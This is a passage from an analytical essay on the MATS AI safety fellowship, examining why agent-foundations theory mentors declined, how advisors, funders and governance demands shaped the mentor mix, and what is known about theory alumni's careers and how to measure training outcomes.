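One reader of *MATS mentor selection* complained that the statistics about advisors weren't enough for outsiders to judge the process, and asked for their names. MATS eventually published ten of the 12 advisors' names. Five of the ten were also on that winter's mentor roster, none of them in the agency track: Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez in oversight and control, Nanda and Lee Sharkey in interpretability, and Marius Hobbhahn in evaluations. Another of the ten, Lawrence Chan, had co-written the critical review of John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda.

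Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. They may still have favored their own fields, since people tend to think their own line of research is important, but the acceptance rates don't consistently show this bias. Interpretability had as many advisors as control, yet its applicants had the lowest acceptance rate of any track, less than half that of oversight and control. This is probably largely because MATS had wanted less interpretability.

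The test is weaker for agent foundations than for the agency track as a whole, because nobody has said how many of the 15 agency applicants worked on agent foundations. If five did, and MATS rejected all five but accepted six of the other ten, the track's acceptance rate would still be 40%.

The timing is better evidence. Advisors' ratings began with Winter 2024-25, but the narrow count had already fallen from five to one a year earlier, so the panel can't have caused that fall. It may have made a recovery harder.

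MATS kept the ten named advisors for Summer 2025 and added at least five: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. Oesterheld and Clifton had been MATS mentors in cooperative AI, and Gietelink Oldenziel works on the mathematics of agents and learning. Judging by their backgrounds, the panel became more favorable to theory. The theory mentors for Summer 2025 are unknown, so we can't tell whether their number grew as a result.

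The panel has since grown to 30. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor "for summer", apparently Summer 2026, up from 115 the summer before. MATS accepted about the top 10% and rejected about the bottom 40% outright. It judged returning mentors in the middle group on their past ratings. For new mentors in that group, it listed agendas that deserved a boost, added mentors for those, and filled the remaining places on merit.

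By these figures, about 28 people got in on ratings alone and nearly 140 were in the middle, so theory's share depends heavily on MATS's own list of agendas. Kidd described these as about 20 "moonshot" bets, each small but together a large part of the portfolio. This is better for theory as a whole, which can be several bets at once, than for agent foundations, which may be only one.

### Growth or loss?

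Theory's share of MATS mentors fell mostly because the program lost theorists, and partly because it added empirical mentors. If all five agent foundations mentors from Winter 2022-23 had stayed, their share would have dropped from 29% to 22% in the next winter's cohort of 23 mentors. It actually dropped to 4%. Growth accounts for about eight of the 25 points, and the loss of theorists accounts for the other 17. Leaving out Critch, who may never have taken part, changes the percentages but gives nearly the same split.

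The broad count of theory mentors, by contrast, went from eight in Winter 2022-23 to six a year later and at least eight in Summer 2026, while the total number of mentors went from 17 to 23 to a planned 100. By this count, the program's growth explains nearly all of the fall in theory's share. Without the mixed streams, the count is still roughly steady, with four largely theoretical mentors in Winter 2023-24 and three such streams in May 2026.

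MATS had supported 47 mentors in total by spring 2024. By that autumn, the total was 69, according to MATS. About 22 new mentors joined that summer, nearly as many as there were in the entire previous cohort.

Rejections can't fully explain why the narrow count fell from five to two in Summer 2023. MATS reported turning down only about two of the people who expressed interest in mentoring that cohort. Even if both were theorists, the other missing mentors either didn't want to return or weren't asked.

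The supply of theorists was also shrinking. MIRI had provided Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar in Winter 2022-23. In spring 2024, Kidd commented under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues that he would have been excited for research on "empirical agent foundations" by Hebbar and four others to continue at MIRI, which was moving into governance. MIRI next appeared on a MATS roster for Winter 2024-25, represented by Lisa Thiergart in the governance track.

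A shortage of interested scholars is a less likely explanation than the shortage of theory mentors. Nearly a third of applicants for Summer 2026 chose the Theory track, although they could choose other tracks as well.

### Why Wentworth and Kosoy stopped

Neither Wentworth nor Kosoy seems to have explained publicly why they stopped mentoring at MATS, and MATS hasn't either. Wentworth's last known cohort was Summer 2023, and Kosoy's was the following winter. Both had therefore left the rosters before the advisors started rating applicants.

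Wentworth and Kosoy appear to have stayed on good terms with MATS. Rocket and colleagues end their retrospective on Winter 2023-24 by thanking Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, who "certainly belong in our hearts". They also credit Wentworth with the idea for a social event at which scholars presented each other's slides without preparation. Kosoy gave a seminar to the same cohort and provided a favorable testimonial.

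Time is one plausible reason. Among the mentors who answered MATS's survey that winter, 74% said mentoring took time from projects they would have pursued anyway. Wentworth may also have found the program too short for the year of training he had in mind. These are guesses, but Kosoy, at least, hadn't lost interest in mentoring, since she later tried to start her own program and then joined another fellowship.

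The numbers are so small that two people's private decisions can look like a policy. If both had mentored in Winter 2024-25, agent foundations would have had 5% to 8% of the 40 mentors (two or three people) instead of 3% at most.

### Funders

Funding could have influenced the mix if a funder told MATS what to support, or if MATS guessed what a funder would like.

Kidd acknowledged in 2023 that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS chose. He largely agreed with those preferences, but he was looking for other donors so that MATS could support more speculative research. Rocket and colleagues similarly write that the number of scholars depended on funding, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors.

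Kidd told Haimes that MATS had survived partly because he tried to understand how its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), made its decisions, and then to build a better version of the same process. He did this by recruiting the kinds of experts the funder consulted, or would have consulted. Haimes thought that choosing mentors according to what gets funded might be a red flag. Kidd disagreed. He said there had been more discussion of research topics in the early days, but for at least two and a half years the funder had trusted MATS to choose without consulting it. Some smaller funders were more selective because they wanted to fill gaps the largest one had left.

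Kidd's answer addresses direct pressure but doesn't rule out indirect pressure. If the same experts advise both the funder and MATS, their doubts about an agenda would probably hurt both its chances of getting a grant and its author's chances of becoming a mentor. Agent foundations would be vulnerable to this because few of the experts work on it. Still, no one has reported a funder asking for fewer theorists, and the agency track's near-average acceptance rate is not evidence of such pressure.

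### "Touching reality"

A third of the Summer 2023 cohort's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. One reader publicly argued that this partly confirmed a worry that MATS was concentrating on work with clear feedback loops and easily recognized results, rather than on more speculative and neglected agendas. The reader compared this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A program that rewards visible results will get projects that produce them, whether or not those projects matter most.

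When asked about the right proportions, the reader suggested perhaps half as much of each, or even less. The two shares, a third and a fifth, add up to 53%, or about 32 of the cohort's 60 scholars. Halving both would have freed about 16 places, three times as many as agent foundations had the next winter.

Kidd replied that MATS was at that point mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning the alignment of systems built with roughly today's methods. He thought that projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. MATS supported speculative agendas as well, for their exploration value and as a hedge. As examples from that summer, he named:

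- agent foundations
- cooperative AI
- simulator theory, which treats a language model as something that can play many characters
- activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity
- "cyborgism", the use of language models to extend a researcher's own thinking

The list is stronger evidence against the criticism that MATS ignored neglected research than against the criticism about feedback loops. Researchers can see within minutes whether activation engineering has changed a model's behavior. Of the areas listed, only agent foundations and part of cooperative AI lacked such a quick check.

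The case for testing ideas empirically is strong for beginners, who learn faster when they find out quickly that they are wrong. The case is weaker for questions about AI systems that don't exist yet, an argument MATS now makes for its theory track.

Kidd's preference for empirical work fits the overall mix, but it is hard to see in the selection figures. If it had greatly hurt theorists' chances once they applied, the agency track should have had a much lower acceptance rate than the others. The preference could still have had an effect before selection, by influencing who MATS invited to apply and who thought it worth applying.

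Kidd gave a further reason in the interview with Haimes, who asked whether MATS was training too many people to carry out research and too few to come up with new directions. Haimes passed on a friend's comparison to training paralegals instead of lawyers. Kidd distinguishes "connectors", who create new lines of research, from "iterators", who have good judgment but work within an existing one. He said that the connectors he talked to, and the people who run labs, had more ideas than they could use and needed people to execute them, which, if true, would justify MATS's emphasis on training iterators.

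Some researchers think all the current ideas will fail and the field needs completely new ones. Kidd responded to this view by asking, "how will you know it when you see it?" He suspected that arguments general enough to rule out every existing approach would also rule out any new one.

Theorists can answer part of this. Mathematics has its own feedback, as when someone found the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. But checking a proof shows only that a theorem is true. Researchers still have to judge whether it is the right theorem for making AI safe, and Kidd's question still applies to that judgment. Asking people who run labs what research needs is also somewhat circular. They already have agendas, so it would be surprising if most of them said they needed different ones.

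When Haimes asked which research needed more attention, Kidd named a certain kind of multi-agent or cooperative AI. Much of the work in that field is game theory, so Kidd does not seem hostile to theory as such.

### The call for more governance

In spring 2024, another reader, who worked in AI policy, objected that MATS had too much interpretability and too little governance. The reader argued that scholars' interests depended on whom MATS selected, and that AI companies could already attract talented researchers while governments found it much harder. The reader wanted MATS to move toward a split similar to that of the ERA fellowship, which planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance or technical governance.

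This critic and the one from 2023 agreed that interpretability took up too much of the program but disagreed about who should get its places. If two-thirds of the 77 scholars in Winter 2024-25 had worked on governance, about 26 would have been left for all the technical tracks combined. Theorists might have fared worse under that plan than under MATS's own.

Kidd replied that MATS had been trying to find governance mentors since Winter 2022-23 and that the shortage was on the mentors' side. For Summer 2023, MATS approached seven people, and one was interested. Before the summer 2024 and early 2025 cohorts, it approached 25 more, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven other researchers who wanted to mentor.

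The effort worked. By Winter 2024-25, governance had 10% of the scholars and six mentors, as many as the whole agency track. Interpretability's share of scholars had fallen from 44% to 23% in a year, while the share in oversight and control had risen from 17% to 31%. The places that both critics wanted to free up went mainly to oversight, control and governance.

Kidd could say exactly how many governance researchers MATS had approached and how many had said yes. MATS has not published these figures for theorists, so outsiders can't tell whether it looked as hard for them.

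## What became of the scholars from theory streams?

The later careers of only four scholars from confirmed theory streams are on public record. One kept working on agent foundations, two moved to empirical work, and one went into policy and then forecasting. MATS has surveyed its alumni more widely but hasn't published results by stream, so outsiders can't tell how theory scholars fared compared with other alumni.

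### Four careers

Thomas Larsen moved furthest from theory. He worked under John Wentworth and Nate Soares, continued at MIRI, and then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, according to MATS's page *Thomas Larsen*. He is now a research lead at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, and is lead author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which illustrates what the group recommends to US policymakers.

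MATS lost a theorist when Larsen left agent foundations, but Larsen's scenarios may have done more to reduce the risk from AI than another few years of theory would have. How to judge that outcome depends on whether MATS ran theory streams to produce theorists or to reduce that risk.

Johannes Treutlein, whom Evan Hubinger mentored in Summer 2022, started a doctorate at Berkeley and joined Anthropic in 2024. MATS describes his work there as alignment stress-testing, which roughly means looking for ways a company's safety measures could fail. Like Hubinger, who also went to Anthropic, he changed his methods more than his subject.

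Vivek Hebbar was also Hubinger's scholar, apparently in the pilot, before leading a stream. Hebbar now works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, and MATS's page on Hebbar lists control and scheming among Hebbar's interests. But Hebbar still writes some theory, including a March 2026 post on making functional decision theory precise. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including in a predictor's simulation of the agent.

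The fourth scholar got a long-term position working on Vanessa Kosoy's agenda and is the only one of the four who clearly stayed in agent foundations.

These four are probably not typical. People with prominent jobs are more likely to have public profiles, while someone who went back to a mathematics department in 2023 may not have one. Two of the best-known founders among MATS alumni, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, aren't good evidence about theory training either, because they joined Hubinger's stream in Winter 2022-23, when its scholars were already starting to work on other topics.

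### The group at MIRI

Ryan Kidd had hoped that five people would continue their "empirical agent foundations" research at MIRI: Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa. Larsen had belonged to the same group. Kwa described the group frankly in the online dialogue *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023).

Hebbar, Barnett and Kwa started in September 2022. Lucassen and Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Gillen joined later. They first tried to characterize the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. Later they looked for basic insights into how an idealized goal-directed mind would think. They would work on a problem for a few days or months, decide it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. Kwa felt they learned very little from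 the directions they dropped.

Soares talked with them for about four hours a day, one week in six. That averages more than three hours a week, well above the one hour MATS expects of its mentors. But if a group started in a mistaken direction just after he left, it could continue for five weeks before he returned. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more of a burden for him.

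Secrecy made the lack of feedback worse. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the group because he thought they were close to insights that would make AI more capable. Members needed his approval to share what he did tell them outside the group. Because they were there to absorb his way of thinking, they had trouble telling which of their own ideas they were free to discuss, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

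Soares's method was to take two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it's impossible, and study concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Kwa had heard that researchers at a Berkeley center did something similar when they studied how to infer people's goals from their behavior. Theorems show that you can't work out someone's goals from behavior alone. Someone who walks past a bakery every morning may dislike bread, or may love it and be on a diet, though a friend could probably guess which. The Berkeley researchers soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments. Kwa said the MIRI group never got that far, and guessed that the Berkeley problem was easier.

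Kwa went part-time in March 2023 and finished that September, "pretty underwhelmed" with the group's output. Kwa attributed this to the members' inexperience, Soares's methods, and the difficulty of communicating with him. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, but none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience, and for many that experience was only MATS. Kwa did learn to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares was trying to teach. This is one member's account, and Soares added his own perspective to the dialogue.

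Kwa wanted projects with better feedback, then did interpretability research at MATS and later joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*. Barnett stayed at MIRI but switched to technical governance, the study of technical ways to regulate AI. Gillen was still working on agent foundations in 2025, when he helped find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. It is unclear what Lucassen did next.

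Only Larsen and Hebbar are confirmed to have been in theory streams. Kwa's known MATS project was under an interpretability mentor and came after Kwa's time at MIRI. Gillen was probably in Wentworth's stream, but this is not certain, and neither are Barnett's and Lucassen's streams.

The group's history suggests that theorists also leave theory because it offers few jobs. A scholar who finished an interpretability stream in 2023 could apply to several companies and nonprofits, but one who wanted to continue in agent foundations had few potential employers. Kwa said MIRI wasn't hiring for this kind of theory, so even excellent training might not have kept many people in the subject.

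### What MATS knows about its alumni

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, from the pilot to Summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. MATS reported that 78% of them were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% doing alignment research independently. One respondent was working on making AI more capable.

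The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni didn't reply and the survey result could be far off. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share was about 36%, and if all of them did, it was about 90%. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It didn't report a response rate, but if it surveyed all of the roughly 446 alumni it had by the end of that year, the rate was about 28%. A table covering 106 respondents shows that at least 83% of those in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, though MATS's written summary gives a lower range of "50–80%+".

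The table is also hard to interpret because all four respondents whose last phase was the spring 2024 extension are counted as working at both a safety organization and a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Perhaps MATS put safety teams at these companies in both columns. MATS warns that the survey is biased toward engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating its results as an upper bound.

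When advertising its Summer 2026 program, MATS said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. It gave no sample size or response rate for these figures. The 80% also includes security, so it doesn't show an improvement on the 78% in the first survey.

A smaller follow-up had less favorable results. MATS contacted scholars about five months after the spring 2024 extension and heard from 18 of the 36. It reported that 61% of respondents were working full-time on AI safety and that three had no job or funding.

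### Why the averages say little about theorists

The 2024 survey is the most relevant because it covers the cohorts with the most theory. Of its 72 respondents, 56 (78%) were working on alignment and 16 were not. If 16 or fewer respondents came from theory streams, the overall figure is compatible with any share of those respondents, from none to all, working on alignment.

In the 2025 survey's cohort table, by contrast, about four-fifths of the respondents attended in Summer 2024 or later, when few mentors worked on agent foundations. If 5% of the respondents came from agent foundations streams, that would be about five people, and one person's job change would move the group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

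Even a breakdown by stream wouldn't settle what counts as success. An alumnus who studied infra-Bayesianism and now tests language models would count as working in AI safety, and so would an independent theorist who lives from one small grant to the next. Another respondent to the 2024 survey, whose stream is unknown, wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now." Theorists may be especially likely to depend on such grants because so few organizations employ them.

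The program can also help people's careers without making them better researchers. In 2025, 32 alumni credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with providing useful connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. A theorist could get the last three benefits even if the stream's research produced no useful results.

A few anonymous remarks in the 2024 survey concern agent foundations. One respondent described their job as "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, so some of that work apparently continued after Kwa left. Another was trying to decompose neural networks into parts, hoping that better interpretability would eventually allow agent foundations research to start properly. Some alumni therefore remained interested in theory, but it's unclear from these remarks how many.

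### One scholar's testimonial

Larsen has said MATS helped him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. He thinks he would have studied infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. After the program, he felt able to focus on the most important parts of the problem and on what confused him most.

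This is a plausible benefit. David Matolcsi, too, was drawn to the most mathematical option and later regretted it. A good mentor could save someone like him a year of work on the wrong theory. This also means a theory stream can succeed when a mentor persuades a scholar to do something else.

But MATS chose this testimonial for a page meant to attract applicants, and alumni who learned little are unlikely to appear there. Larsen doesn't explain how he measured his speed of learning, and nobody can observe the year he would have spent alone. He also had two mentors and many colleagues, so it's unclear how much the theory training contributed. Rohan called Wentworth's course "a very good experience" in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, but satisfaction with a course isn't a measure of research skill.

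Comparing MATS with solitary study may overstate the program's benefit. Kidd has argued that it should be compared with what junior researchers would otherwise do, which is apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some of them would find a mentor, so the program's advantage over that alternative could be much smaller than threefold.

### How to judge theory training

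MATS once wrote that defining "good alignment research" is "very complicated" and merits a separate post. Counting papers and citations doesn't require a definition, but it favors empirical work. When advertising Summer 2026, MATS reported an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of its papers had at least 37 citations each. A theory paper with 30 citations might be a big success in a field as small as agent foundations, but it would not raise the h-index.

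Averages have a similar problem. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports a mean of 41.7 citations but a median of one publication for the 26 people whose last phase was the Winter 2023-24 main program. A single paper with 449 citations, like the one on whether models recognize their own writing, would raise the mean of a group that size by about 17. The data also begin with that cohort, so they leave out all of Wentworth's known streams.

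Counts of scholars' output also depend on when they are taken. By May 2026, only 12 of the 87 scholars from the previous winter had a recorded publication, even though most were probably doing experiments. Theorists usually need longer. An early count can also be too high, since a tally of theorems in August 2025 might have included Wentworth and Lorell's flawed proof about natural latents.

MATS gets faster feedback from mentors' ratings. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors are also usually rating scholars they chose and projects they influenced. Kosoy took Matolcsi's criticism of her theory seriously, but a more defensive mentor could have given such a scholar a low rating, and MATS would have had trouble recognizing that it was unfair.

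A direct test of skill would avoid some of these problems. On the first day, scholars could get a vague claim about agents and a few hours to turn it into a precise conjecture. They would get a different claim on the last day, and theorists from other streams would grade both answers without knowing which came first. MATS would have to swap the claims for half the scholars in case one was easier. It would also need a comparison group, since people might improve with ten weeks of practice on their own. The test wouldn't take years, but it would measure only part of what a theorist does.

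The natural comparison for these scholars' careers is with applicants who nearly got in. In three years, MATS could follow up with the 75 theory applicants whom streams ranked in Summer 2026, 36 of whom received offers. Those with and without offers would still differ, because streams presumably ranked the strongest applicants highest, and some applicants probably joined empirical streams. The groups are also small. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of the others were doing safety research by then, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts.

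Kidd has said that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be better than an internal one. Such a team could start by matching each response in MATS's existing surveys to the scholar's stream.
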